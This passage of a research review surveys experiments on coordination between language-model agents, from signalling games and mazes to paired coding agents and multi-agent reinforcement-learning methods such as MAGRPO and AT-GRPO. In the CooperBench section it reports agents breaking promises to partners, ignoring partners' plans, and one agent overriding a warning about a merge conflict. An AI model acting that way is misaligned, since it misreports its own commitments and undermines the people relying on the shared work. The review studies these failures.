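| Cat and Dog | −0.75 → 5.00 | 53% → 0% | 4.50 → 5.00 | 9% → 0% |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | 95.8 → 50.0 | 4% → 0% | 82.7 → 50.0 | 16% → 0% |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 → 8.22 | 23% → 5% | 8.92 → 7.64 | 10% → 18% |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.7 → −15.9 | 14% → 30% | −13.0 → −13.7 | 10% → 10% |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 → 0.97 | 34% → 3% | 0.78 → 0.84 | 22% → 16% |

Caution lowers scores in Ad Hoc Conventions, which is essentially Cat and Dog repeated for ten rounds. Revealing the answer every time earns 50. If the players instead risk a signal in the first round and the guess is right, they keep that meaning and finish with 100. If the guess is wrong, they both learn from the loss that the signal means the opposite, and they finish with 80. Both results are much better than 50, but agents with the definition revealed the answer in every round, which reduced failures but also led to a much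 lower score.

In Brittle Bridge, the definition sometimes led to deadlock, as each agent waited for the other to step onto the bridge first. One of them has to go first, and any rule for deciding which is arbitrary. The definition applies even when a convention is reliable. Gemini 3 Pro's separately written programs for Cat and Dog all agreed and scored 10, but adding the definition reduced the score to 5.

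Hayler and colleagues next searched automatically for a better definition. GPT-5.4 proposed changes to a set of candidate texts, such as adding or rewording a rule. Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a critic revised the programs to comply with each candidate. The search kept the texts whose programs worked best together. The selected text is about a third as long as the hand-written version. It recommends actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and warns against those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. It improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play as a text agent more than the hand-written version did, and modestly improved results when programs by different models played together.

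Hayler and colleagues gave four models worked examples of good coordination in three other games, then had them play Cat and Dog. The average score across all 16 pairings was 3.3 without examples, 4.3 with them, and 5.0 with the hand-written definition. Each pairing played only five games, so the gain from examples may be noise.

The definitions do not solve the harder parts of coordination. Neither version raised scores in the reduced Hanabi, where players have to use signals to do well, and the hand-written one did little for programs except in two of the games. An agent also needs to judge when a convention is safe to use or worth establishing, which it cannot learn from a general warning against conventions. The proposal also depends on competing developers adopting the same text. In Cat and Dog, though, a cautious Alice can get most of the benefit alone, because almost any Bob will name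 an animal he can see. Hayler and colleagues suggest that developers could eventually reward compliance with the definition during post-training, which would make it part of a training method.

### Copies of the same model

Agents from one provider often run on the same model, so they might coordinate by predicting that a copy will reason as they do. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu et al., 2026) tested this with 13 models in one-round games without messages. The prompt told each copy that the other players ran the same model. The researchers also changed the order of the options so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination.

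They compared each pair's combined reward a with the reward N at an equilibrium of the game, choosing the worst equilibrium in which all players behave alike. With O as the best possible combined reward and W as the worst, the score is:

s = (a − N)/(O − N) if a is at least N, and (a − N)/(N − W) if it is lower

In one of their examples, two players receive 3 and 2 if they both choose A, and 1.2 each at the equilibrium, where they choose at random. If both choose A, their total payoff is a = 5, compared with N = 2.4 at the equilibrium. This is the best possible result and scores 1. A score of 0 means the copies did no better than the equilibrium, and −1 is the worst possible result.

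Copies of the same model generally did well when they had to make the same choice. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored a perfect 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. Several small open-weight models also did well in games that reward matching. But when the players had to choose different actions, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B scored below −0.5, because the copies kept making the same choice.

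If two copies of a model each choose the first of two options with the same probability q, they choose differently with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 0.5. Choosing at random already achieves 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0, so copies that behave identically cannot score higher. GPT-5.6 Luna scored above 0, so it must have behaved differently in the two positions. It probably used the fact that the researchers queried one copy as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. In practice, a developer could give copies different names or numbers so that they can behave differently.

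The models did much worse in teams, but only the 11 open-weight models, which have at most 14 billion parameters, were tested this way. Sinishaw and colleagues could not afford to run the two commercial models. Two teams of two or three copies played each other, and in one of the games both teams earned more if their members spread across the actions in similar proportions. The best models scored 0.13 in this game when there were two actions, and one of them, Gemma 4 e4B, fell to −0.12 when there were three. An agent with several partners has to predict how they will split among the actions, which is harder than matching one copy.

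### Mazes and survival games with communication

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes to see whether mismatched conventions disappear when agents can talk and ask what a signal means. The researchers made two copies of each six-by-six maze and hid about half the squares in each, so that the two copies together showed the whole maze. Two agents each received one copy and had to agree on every move. An agent also solved the mazes alone, once with the full map and once with both partial maps.

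About half of the models solved nearly every maze alone with the full map. With both partial maps, about a third of the models did significantly worse. Almost all of them did worse still when paired with a copy of themselves. Since the single agent with two partial maps had the same information as the pair, the difficulty of combining the maps does not explain the second drop. The pair also followed a harder procedure, because both agents had to approve each move, so the test measures the total drop in performance from working through conversation.

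Two copies of Grok 3 used conflicting conventions even while talking to each other. One gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in both systems, so the agents had no early sign that they disagreed. OpenAI's o3 avoided such problems by opening with a full description of its coordinate system and a request for the missing squares. The weaker GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but did not propose a system for naming positions.

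When o3 and GPT-4.1 mini worked together, their score depended on which model sent the first message. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, they scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, because o3 partly copied its partner's vaguer style. Davidson and colleagues then had o3 write only the first message before a second copy of GPT-4.1 mini replaced it. That message greatly improved the result, even though o3 had seen only half the maze. Bringing o3 in later helped less.

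Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should train models to collaborate, though their own experiment suggests that part of the gap could be closed without training. The weak models could follow a clear convention once they had one, so a developer could supply it in the prompt or in a fixed message format. This works when the task is known and the developers cooperate, but agents that meet on unfamiliar tasks would have to recognise for themselves what they need to agree on.

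*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (June 2026) tests longer cooperation in ALEM, a survival game in which three agents explore, trade, build and fight. Some tasks require agents to act on the same target in the same step. In others, one agent starts a job and another has to finish it within a short time. Each agent has a speciality. Harder settings make agents worse at tasks outside their speciality, allow less time for handovers and more often require the whole team to take part. The agents can send messages and keep private notes.

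The benchmark scores coordination separately from ordinary progress. It also includes agents that learned the game from scratch through multi-agent reinforcement learning, with no language pretraining. Training these agents for a billion steps took less than two days on a single graphics processor. The table gives results for the hardest setting, as percentages of the maximum reward in each category.

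| Team | Ordinary tasks | Coordination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8 | 17.5 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| Average of 13 language models | 5.6 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 12.2 | 5.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained agents, 1 billion steps | 13.6 | 17.6 | 15.3 |
| Three people, one session | 24.4 | 18.9 | 22.1 |

GPT-5.4 ranked second among the language models on ordinary tasks but coordinated less well than the much weaker Gemma 4 26B, so a model can be good at the game without being good at teamwork. The trained agents matched Gemini 3.1 Pro and far outscored the average language model, but they had practised this one game for a billion steps, while the language models had only been given the rules. The comparison shows that agents with cheap specialised training can match the best general-purpose model in the test,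 but not that they could coordinate on anything else. The human players were three of the benchmark's designers, and they reached their score in 455 of the 10,000 available steps.

In ALEM, removing messages cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score from 17.5 to 5.3 and Gemma 4 31B's from 8.8 to 3.8. Reducing the models' reasoning lowered the scores less, to 9.7 for Gemini and 5.5 for Gemma. Gemma scored 0.7 when the prompt left out the rules for joint tasks and the on-screen cues about them, so it depended heavily on explicit information about when to cooperate.

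Teams of different models coordinated worse than their members did when teamed with copies of themselves, by 3.3 percentage points on average, but did slightly better at ordinary tasks. This fits the idea that different models have different habits, though the experiment covered only six mixed teams. Coordination also depended on which model played which role. A team of Gemini and two Gemma models scored 5.0 on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 with Gemini as the miner, while the same three models averaged 11.9 in teams of copies.

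### Pairs of coding agents

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests coordination in software development, where failures have practical consequences. Its 652 tasks are based on 12 open-source code libraries. In each task, two agents add different features to the same code. They work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The researchers then merge the two versions and run the tests for both features. A small model fixes trivial conflicts, such as formatting differences, so that these do not count as failures.

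Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both features. In a later version of the study, Khatua and colleagues report that human pairs working under the same constraints completed nine tasks in ten, compared with three in ten for the agents, so dividing the work did not make the tasks impossible. They also found that pairs of the best models failed about half the time even on tasks where each agent could write its own feature when working alone, so poor coding skill cannot explain those failures.

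The researchers also tested larger groups on 46 of the tasks. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is expected because a larger group has more parts that can go wrong. But if each agent handled one feature and succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent results, about 57% of three-agent groups and 47% of four-agent groups would succeed, clearly more than actually did.

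Messages did not significantly raise the success rate, although agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. They did reduce conflicts between the two versions. When an agent shared a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had a conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents used messages to agree on where each would edit but often failed to agree on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines but still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use. This may be why messages helped more in ALEM, where much of the problem is meeting at the right place and time.

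Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent knew its partner's plan but worked as though the partner would not carry it out. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and in 26% communication broke down, for example when an agent did not answer a direct question. In an example from Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), one agent warned that adding a certain section would cause a conflict, and the other replied that it would add the complete section anyway.

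Ordinary training may contribute to the first of these problems. Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust claims they cannot check, which is sensible with users who may try to mislead them. But when a coding partner is working on a separate copy of the code, a model has to trust the partner's claims until the merge. They did not test this explanation by changing how a model was trained.

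CooperBench is closer to real work than the games are, but its failure rate doesn't apply to software projects in general, because the researchers chose features likely to interfere with each other. In 77% of the tasks, even their own reference solutions conflicted. A project manager would normally try to avoid dividing work this way, or would have one agent finish before the other started.

According to Stanford HAI, the researchers believe that better prompts will not solve the problem, because optimising them brought only marginal gains, and that developers will have to train models to collaborate. They did not train a model themselves, so their evidence for training comes from the successful runs, in which agents sometimes divided roles clearly, assigned exact line ranges or offered each other a choice between complete plans. Reinforcement learning can make such behaviour more common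 if it occurs often enough to be rewarded. If the success rate were 25% on every task, about 10% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so a method such as GRPO would usually have a successful attempt to reinforce.

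## Training experiments with one reward shared by the team

In 2025 Liu and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning could teach pairs of small language models to work together. Their method, multi-agent GRPO (MAGRPO), extends GRPO from one model to a team and gives every agent the same reward. This experiment and the later ones in this section all use post-training and come from the same group at Northeastern University.

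### How multi-agent GRPO works

Training starts with a task, such as a coding problem. Each agent receives its own prompt and writes G responses without seeing what the others write. The trainer combines the agents' first responses into one joint answer, their second responses into another, and so on, and gives each of the G joint answers one reward. It then updates every agent based on how far each joint answer's reward is above or below the group's average.

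The agents may work over several turns. The advantage of attempt g at turn t is:

Aₜ(g) = Rₜ(g) − (1/G) Σₖ Rₜ(k)

Rₜ(g) is the total reward that attempt g earns from turn t to the last turn. The sum runs over all G attempts, so the second term is the group's average. With a single turn, this is the GRPO formula applied to the team's score, without dividing by the standard deviation.

The trainer then adjusts the weights θᵢ of each agent i to increase this quantity:

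J(θᵢ) = E[ (1/G) Σ_g Aₜ(g) log πᵢ(aᵢₜ(g) | hᵢₜ(g)) ]

Here aᵢₜ(g) is agent i's response at turn t of attempt g, and hᵢₜ(g) is everything that agent has read and written up to that point. The policy πᵢ gives the probability of the response, and E is the average over tasks and sampled attempts. The advantage has no index i because it is the same for every agent, but each agent's policy depends only on that agent's own history.

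MAGRPO also leaves out GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Liu and colleagues set the usual penalty for drifting from the original model to zero so that the agents could change more, although their appendix lists a small penalty for the writing tasks.

Suppose one agent writes a helper function, another writes the main function that uses it, and the trainer scores four joint answers. The average reward is 0.5.

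| Joint answer | Helper function | Main function | Reward | Advantage for both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sound | Sound | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Sound | Misses a special case | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong for some inputs | Sound | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | Sound | Does not run | 0 | −0.5 |

The helper in the fourth answer is sound, but the update makes it less likely because the main function failed. If it is identical to the helper in the first answer, the two updates cancel out and the helper agent learns nothing from the group. The sound main function in the third answer gets no credit either. The shared reward causes this credit-assignment noise. Running each of the four helpers with each of the four main functions would show which function caused each failure, but MAGRPO scores only the four original pairs.

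### Writing with two small models

In the writing experiments, two copies of Qwen3-1.7B worked in parallel without communicating. In one task, one copy wrote a short summary of a Reddit post and the other wrote a detailed one. In the second task, they turned the abstract of a scientific paper into an introduction, with one copy covering the background and the other the methods.

The reward measured the form of the text. To get full marks for structure, the detailed summary had to be 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one and contain at least twice as many different words. The agents also earned points for sharing some vocabulary and using several types of transition word. The table shows total scores as percentages of the reward scale.

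| Method | Summaries | Introductions | Response time for summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untrained 4-billion-parameter model | 36.7 | 44.9 | 6.6 s |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 23.2 | 59.6 | 2.1 s |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 21.7 | 87.7 | 4.3 s |
| Untrained pair, after one round of discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 4.3 s |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, in parallel | 94.5 | 93.1 | 2.1 s |

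These gains look larger than they are. In the summary task, most of the improvement came from the structure score, which rose from 25.9 to 98.7. The prompts asked for a brief summary and a detailed one but did not give the required ratio of lengths, so the untrained models lost points for missing it. The reward also did not measure whether a summary was accurate, and Liu and colleagues used the same measures to evaluate the result. The experiment therefore shows that a shared reward can teach two agents to coordinate the lengths of their texts without communicating, but not that the summaries became more useful to a reader.

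None of the alternatives in the table was trained. In January 2026, the same group trained a single 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on the same tasks, leaving out the parts of the reward specific to cooperation (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning Decentralized LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Actor Critic*). It scored 91.7 on summaries and 91.0 on introductions, against 93.5 and 93.1 for the pair in that study. Training a single model on the reward therefore achieved most of the gain. The pair's main advantage was speed, at 1.8 seconds per summary against 4.1 for the single model, and even the untrained pair was fast because its two small models ran in parallel.

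### Coding without communication

The coding experiments are a better test because whether a program works is not a matter of taste. The researchers trained the same pair of 3-billion-parameter coding models they had tested without training, and again one wrote a helper function while the other wrote the main function. The main agent's prompt mentioned that a helper existed but not what it did, so the agent had to guess what its partner would write.

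Liu and colleagues gave the reward in levels. The agents first earned points for defining both functions, then for correct syntax, then for the share of tests that the program passed. They received a final bonus if the main function called the helper and did more than pass on its result. If a program failed completely at one level, the agents earned nothing at the next.

Many of the 164 problems in HumanEval, such as finding the length of a string, are too simple to split between two agents. The researchers therefore built a second set, CoopHumanEval, which combines HumanEval problems that two agents can usefully divide with some new ones. One problem in the set is to find the nth number that is both prime and in the Fibonacci sequence. The table gives the percentage of tests passed, averaged over ten runs.

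| Method | CoopHumanEval | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 40.1 | 42.5 |
| Untrained pair, after one round of discussion | 41.9 | 41.2 |
| Untrained pair, one after the other | 55.2 | 56.4 |
| One untrained 7-billion-parameter model | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| The same 7-billion-parameter model after GRPO | 66.7 | 65.6 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, one turn | 71.2 | 61.6 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO, several turns | 75.0 | 68.4 |

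The clearest result is on CoopHumanEval, where the trained pair scored 71.2% and the untrained pair scored 40.1%. Both pairs used the same models and prompts and could not communicate, so the difference comes from training. The trained pair also did much better than an untrained pair in which the main agent could read its partner's finished helper code.

The lead over a single trained model is much less certain. In one turn it is 4.5 points, which is less than the value of one test problem (6.25 points) if CoopHumanEval has only 16, as the group's later papers list. Averaging over ten runs reduces the effect of randomness in training, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems. The pair was also no faster than the single model, taking 1.5 seconds against 1.4.

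The 75.0% result is not directly comparable with the single model's 66.7%, because the single model had one attempt and no feedback. The pair could revise its code between turns, using error reports from a syntax checker and from running the program. An appendix also describes a version in which Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, read the code and the tests and suggested corrections. The extra 3.8 points over the one-turn pair may therefore reflect the feedback as much as better teamwork.

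On ordinary HumanEval, the one-turn pair passed fewer tests than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. With feedback, the pair did slightly better than the trained model, but Liu and colleagues do not consider the improvement significant. They attribute the weak results to problems that cannot be meaningfully divided, which make the training signal noisy. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the pair's advantage depends on someone selecting suitable tasks in advance.

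Training seems largely to have made good joint answers more frequent, since the untrained models could already produce most of them when the main agent could read the helper's output. With ten attempts at each CoopHumanEval problem, the untrained pair working one after the other produced at least one fully correct answer for 87.5% of the problems. The trained pair reached 87.5% with feedback and 81.2% without it, while the untrained pair working in parallel reached 68.8%.

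The only trained baseline was the single model. Liu and colleagues did not train a pair whose members work one after the other, or train only the main agent beside a fixed helper. Either could have performed just as well. They also did not train a pair with individual rewards, so these results don't test their argument that a shared reward is better than individual ones.

### How the agents divided the work

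Liu and colleagues describe four patterns in the trained pairs' programs.

| Pattern | What the main function does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback | Tries the helper, and uses its own full solution if the helper crashes | Finding the larger of two values that may be numbers or text |
| Decorator | Leaves the core of the problem to the helper and adds a check or a change of format | Checking whether a text reads the same backwards, after dealing with empty text |
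| Coordinator | Splits the input into parts, sends each to the helper and joins the results | Swapping capital and small letters, one character at a time |
| Strategy filter | Uses the helper's answer to choose between branches | Returning one value if a number is prime and another if it is not |

The main agent usually chose the fallback or decorator pattern. This is sensible for an agent that cannot see its partner's code, because the main function works even when the helper fails. Removing the wall is a similarly safe choice for Alice in the Cat and Dog game. But a fallback divides the work inefficiently, because it solves the whole problem a second time.

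Some of the other examples also show little division of work. In the program that swaps capital and small letters, the helper could already process a whole text, so the main function's loop was unnecessary. The reward may have encouraged this, since the agents earned a bonus when the main function used the helper and added something of its own. The bonus also means that the agents did not start using helpers spontaneously. Their share of the available cooperation reward on CoopHumanEval rose from 24.0% to 83.7%, but they were trained partly to increase this reward.

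The researchers, not the agents, decided which agent would write the helper. *History Matters* (2026), which proposes a way to train the choice of which agent to use, points out that MAGRPO improves what agents write within a fixed procedure. Liu and colleagues expect richer divisions of labour in projects with many files, but experiments in which models of this size write functions of a few lines cannot test that.

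### Adding a critic for longer tasks

MAGRPO becomes harder to use when a task has many turns. After the first turn, the attempts in a group have different histories. *MAS-OPD* (2026), which uses MAGRPO as a baseline, notes that attempts in such workflows may end up with different prompts, so a low score at a later turn may simply reflect a bad start. The trainer can avoid this by sampling a new group of K joint answers from every history it reaches, but the number of responses then grows very quickly. With n agents and H turns, Liu and colleagues calculate it as:

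N = nK(K^H − 1)/(K − 1)

For two agents and groups of four, this gives 8 responses for one turn, 40 for two turns and 680 for four turns. The researchers reduced the group size to two in their four-turn experiments. This needs only 60 responses but gives a noisier estimate of the average.

The alternative is an actor-critic method, with the kind of centralised critic that the group had avoided in 2025. In January 2026 it used another language model as the critic, which reads the agents' histories and estimates how much reward the team will still earn. The trainer replaces the group comparison with:

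δₜ = rₜ + γV(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

Here rₜ is the team's reward at turn t, V is the critic's estimate, hₜ is the history of all the agents before the turn, and γ is the discount factor. Suppose the critic expects 2 more points before a turn, the turn earns 0.5, and the critic then expects another 1.8. With γ = 1, δ is 0.5 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.3, so the responses in that turn become more likely. The trainer can judge a turn before the team finishes the task. The critic helps divide credit between turns but not between agents, because every agent receives the same δ.

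The study compares this centralised critic with separate critics, each of which receives only one agent's history. It also includes two building tasks in Minecraft. In one, two agents with different materials build letters, and in the other they build a house while defending themselves against spiders. The score for these tasks is the overlap between the target and the finished structure, divided by the total space the two cover. The coding pair now consists of one model with 3 billion parameters and one with 4 billion.

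| Method | Summaries | CoopHumanEval | Letters | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained with GRPO | 91.7 | 61.8 | 46.1 | 54.6 |
| One model trained with a critic | 94.7 | 62.5 | 49.8 | 55.9 |
| Untrained pair, in parallel | 22.7 | 50.0 | 5.9 | 46.1 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO | 93.5 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.9 |
| Pair with separate critics | 95.4 | 59.1 | 44.6 | 46.8 |
| Pair with a centralised critic | 95.2 | 75.2 | 68.5 | 52.7 |

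The centralised critic made little difference to the final score in short tasks, but it raised the score by 18 points when the task was building letters over four turns. On CoopHumanEval, training with the critic settled after about 2,000 steps instead of 5,000. It still took 11.1 hours on an H200 processor, compared with 4.5 for MAGRPO, because the trainer also had to run and update the critic. A developer with a two-turn task might therefore prefer MAGRPO, which is simpler.

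Separate critics did worse than MAGRPO on every task except writing. Each critic has to predict the team's reward from one agent's history while the other agent keeps changing, which is the non-stationarity problem that independent learners face.

The Minecraft results rest on very little data, with eight structures for training and two for testing in each task. A single trained model built the best house, even though the single models had only one turn and the pairs received further instructions after each turn. Liu and colleagues explain that the single model did not have to guess what a partner was doing. Splitting a task requires agents to coordinate, so a team does better than a single agent only if its benefits outweigh that difficulty.

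### Training agents to predict their partners

A shared reward encourages agents to anticipate one another only indirectly. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adds a direct incentive. Each agent gets a small extra network that keeps a running summary of what the agent has seen and what its partner has told it. During training, this network has to predict facts the agent cannot observe, such as which pillars can safely support a bridge, and the type of action the partner is taking, such as building, scouting, sending a message or doing nothing. The trainer checks these predictions against the complete record of the episode. After training, the network uses only information available to its own agent.

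Chen and colleagues tested pairs of 4-billion-parameter models on six tasks. The table gives success rates for four tasks and answer scores for the two question tasks, all as percentages. The first pair uses the centralised critic alone.

| Task | Test cases | One trained model | Trained pair | Pair that predicts its partner | Pair that predicts partner and hidden facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
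| Gathering resources | 7 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge | 3 | 30.1 | 80.6 | 89.3 | 94.4 |
| Questions across two languages | 30 | 51.9 | 45.1 | 50.9 | 53.2 |
| Questions across text and tables | 15 | 19.7 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 15 | 55.8 | 59.2 | 64.5 | 77.5 |
| Reorganising files | 13 | 66.9 | 58.9 | 64.6 | 73.0 |

Predicting the partner improved the pair's score on all six tasks, by 2 to 9 points. This fits the theoretical argument that ordinary training gives a model no reason to estimate what its partner will do. But the new network also receives a clear summary of the situation, while the ordinary pair has to extract that information from long messages. Chen and colleagues did not test the network without its prediction tasks, so some of the gain may come from the clearer input. The test sets are also very small, particularly the three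 bridges.

The evaluation is better than the one in the 2025 writing experiments because it measured whether the agents completed the task or found the right answer. The researchers still wrote detailed rewards by hand, with points for useful messages and partial progress.

The single model beat the ordinary trained pair on two tasks. When reorganising files, one member of the pair could only read and the other could only make changes, so they had to pass on every file location a turn in advance. The single model could do both, and even the best pair beat it by only 6 points. In bridge building, where two agents could work from opposite sides, the best pair led by 64 points. How well a task could be divided between agents mattered more here than any change to the training method.

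### Learning from comparisons

All these methods need a program that can score the team's work, which is hard to write for something like a travel plan. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, replace the score with comparisons. An annotator looks at two attempts by a team and picks the better one. The method assumes that the probability of preferring attempt y to attempt y′ is:

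P(y preferred to y′) = σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

R is the unknown quality of an attempt. If one attempt is better by 1 point, the annotator should prefer it about 73% of the time. One version of the method trains a reward model to estimate R from the comparisons and then applies MAGRPO with the estimated rewards. The other updates the agents directly by minimising:

L = −log σ( η log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − η log[π(l)/π₀(l)] )

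Here w is the preferred attempt and l is the rejected one, π is the probability that the current team produces an attempt, π₀ is the probability under the original models, and η sets the strength of the comparison. Because the agents write separately, π is the product of their individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with one term for each agent. Every agent therefore learns to make its own part of the preferred attempt more likely and its part of the rejected attempt less likely, even if its part of the rejected attempt was sound.

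The researchers tested both versions on summaries, CoopHumanEval, calls to software tools and short travel plans. In the table, the coordinator is one larger model that writes the whole team's answer.

| Method | Summaries | Coding | Tool calls | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| Pair trained with MAGRPO on programmed rewards | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |
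| Pair trained with a learned reward | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Pair trained directly on comparisons | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |
| Coordinator trained with a learned reward | 92.0 | 64.4 | 38.5 | 76.4 |
| Coordinator trained directly on comparisons | 87.4 | 65.8 | 48.3 | 73.6 |
| Ordinary single model trained with a learned reward | 79.4 | 65.0 | 48.3 | 75.6 |

Comparisons were enough to improve the pair in most cases, but the results were usually well below those with a programmed reward. Direct training made the travel plans much worse than before. Liu and colleagues write that their approach comes close to training with programmed rewards. Their best configurations for summaries and travel plans do, but the one for travel plans is a coordinator, which has no partner to coordinate with. Agents that worked separately with a learned reward did worse than an ordinary single model on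 everything except summaries, although their travel plans met the user's full budget and preferences more often (13.1% against 5.6%).

The coding figures allow only rough comparisons. Several match the January study's exactly, even though the later paper lists a different subset of CoopHumanEval as its test set and a different pair of models.

A program made every comparison between attempts by calculating a hidden reward for each and always preferring the attempt with the higher reward. The researchers also used this reward to select the best examples for training. Real users would judge less consistently, and there would be no hidden reward for selecting examples. The study therefore shows how much information a team can recover from perfect comparisons, which is probably more than it could recover from real users' judgements.

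Its most useful finding is that the pair learned better from new attempts produced during training than from a fixed set of examples. The pair scored 23.0% on coding after training directly on a fixed set of comparisons between the untrained models' attempts. It scored 58.5% when it produced new attempts as it learned, with the same total number of comparisons. Enlarging the fixed set did not help, because training kept settling on programs in which one agent did all the work and the other stayed idle. The researchers suggest that the untrained models rarely cooperated, so the examples contained little cooperation. Records of untrained teams may be similarly poor material for midtraining.

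Examples from stronger models did not reliably solve this problem. Using comparison attempts from a model four times as large lowered the summary score with a learned reward from 86.3 to 66.5. Attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much more capable model, raised the directly trained pair's coding score from 58.8 to 65.7 but lowered its summary score from 92.9 to 74.6. The researchers say this happens because small agents cannot always reproduce what a stronger model does.

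Nearly all the experiments with a shared reward used two agents. In the preference study, adding a third agent raised the untrained team's score on tool calls from 12.8% to 17.5%. After training with a learned reward, however, the team of three scored only 18.4%, while the pair scored 22.7%. The researchers attribute this partly to harder credit assignment in the larger team. On travel plans, the trained team of three did slightly better than the pair, with 72.6% against 70.5%.

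## Training experiments that divide credit among agents

With a shared reward such as MAGRPO's, every agent gets the same score whether or not its own work helped. Several research groups have therefore tried to score each agent more on its own contribution. Their experiments are all done in post-training, and most use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the first attempts, which date from 2024. CORY, by Ma and colleagues, trains agents that act in sequence, but it gives everything in a run the same score. MALT, by Motwani and colleagues, trains a generator, a verifier and a refiner. It samples a tree of continuations from each role's outputs, uses the tree to label each output as good or bad, and trains the models on the labels.

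### Comparing answers within the same role and turn

GRPO's comparisons are unfair when the attempts in a group have different prompts. This happens when one agent writes a program, another writes tests for it, and both then revise their work, because each attempt's second prompt contains its own earlier code and tests. Comparing only answers to identical prompts does not help, since each second-turn answer is then alone in its group and its advantage is its reward minus itself, which is zero.

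Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) solve this in *Stronger-MAS* with a method called AT-GRPO. At every turn, each agent writes four candidate responses to the same prompt. The trainer scores the four and compares them only with one another. The best candidate becomes the agent's move, and the next agent continues from there. With two agents and four turns, this takes 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 responses. Sampling a new group from every history, as MAGRPO can, would take 680.

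The reward for agent i at turn t combines a team score and a personal score:

rₜ,ᵢ = α · r(team)ₜ + r(own)ₜ,ᵢ

Zhao and colleagues set α to 1. In coding, the team score is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The programmer's own score is mostly that same share, plus small amounts for code that compiles and runs. The tester's own score depends mainly on whether a known correct solution passes its tests, so a tester that writes a faulty test loses reward even if the programmer's code is correct.

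This method needs a way to score every response immediately. Zhao and colleagues prove that always continuing from the best-scoring candidate is optimal, assuming that a higher immediate score never leads to a worse final result. A clarifying question to a partner could violate that assumption, because it earns no score at first but may prevent the task from failing later.

The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B as percentages. The tasks are, in order, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets), finding a path across a grid, three programming tests and three sets of competition mathematics. Each agent in the AT-GRPO team has its own weights.

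| Test | Trained single agent | Untrained team | Team with ordinary GRPO | Team with AT-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (4 × 4) | 54.0 | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Sokoban | 14.0 | 16.0 | 30.0 | 98.0 |
| Path planning | 47.0 | 71.0 | 96.0 | 96.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.7 | 28.0 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| APPS | 37.0 | 44.4 | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| CodeContests | 12.1 | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 18.3 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 57.0 |
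| AIME 2025 | 26.7 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.8 | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.6 |

The team scored lower after ordinary GRPO than with no training on all six coding and mathematics tests, which fits the argument about mismatched prompts. On Sudoku and path planning, however, ordinary GRPO did as well as AT-GRPO. AT-GRPO's gains over the untrained team were small in coding, at 0.5 to 5.1 points, and negligible on OlympiadBench. Its gains on the two AIME tests were much larger, but each test has only 30 problems.

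Sokoban shows most clearly what the agents learned. In one example, an agent with a programming tool worked out a path for the box. Before training, its partner walked along that path without the box and hit a wall. After training, the partner went behind the box and pushed it along the path. A team rewarded only for success and correct formatting still scored 93%, so detailed hints in the reward, such as a bonus for avoiding dead ends, do not explain the result.

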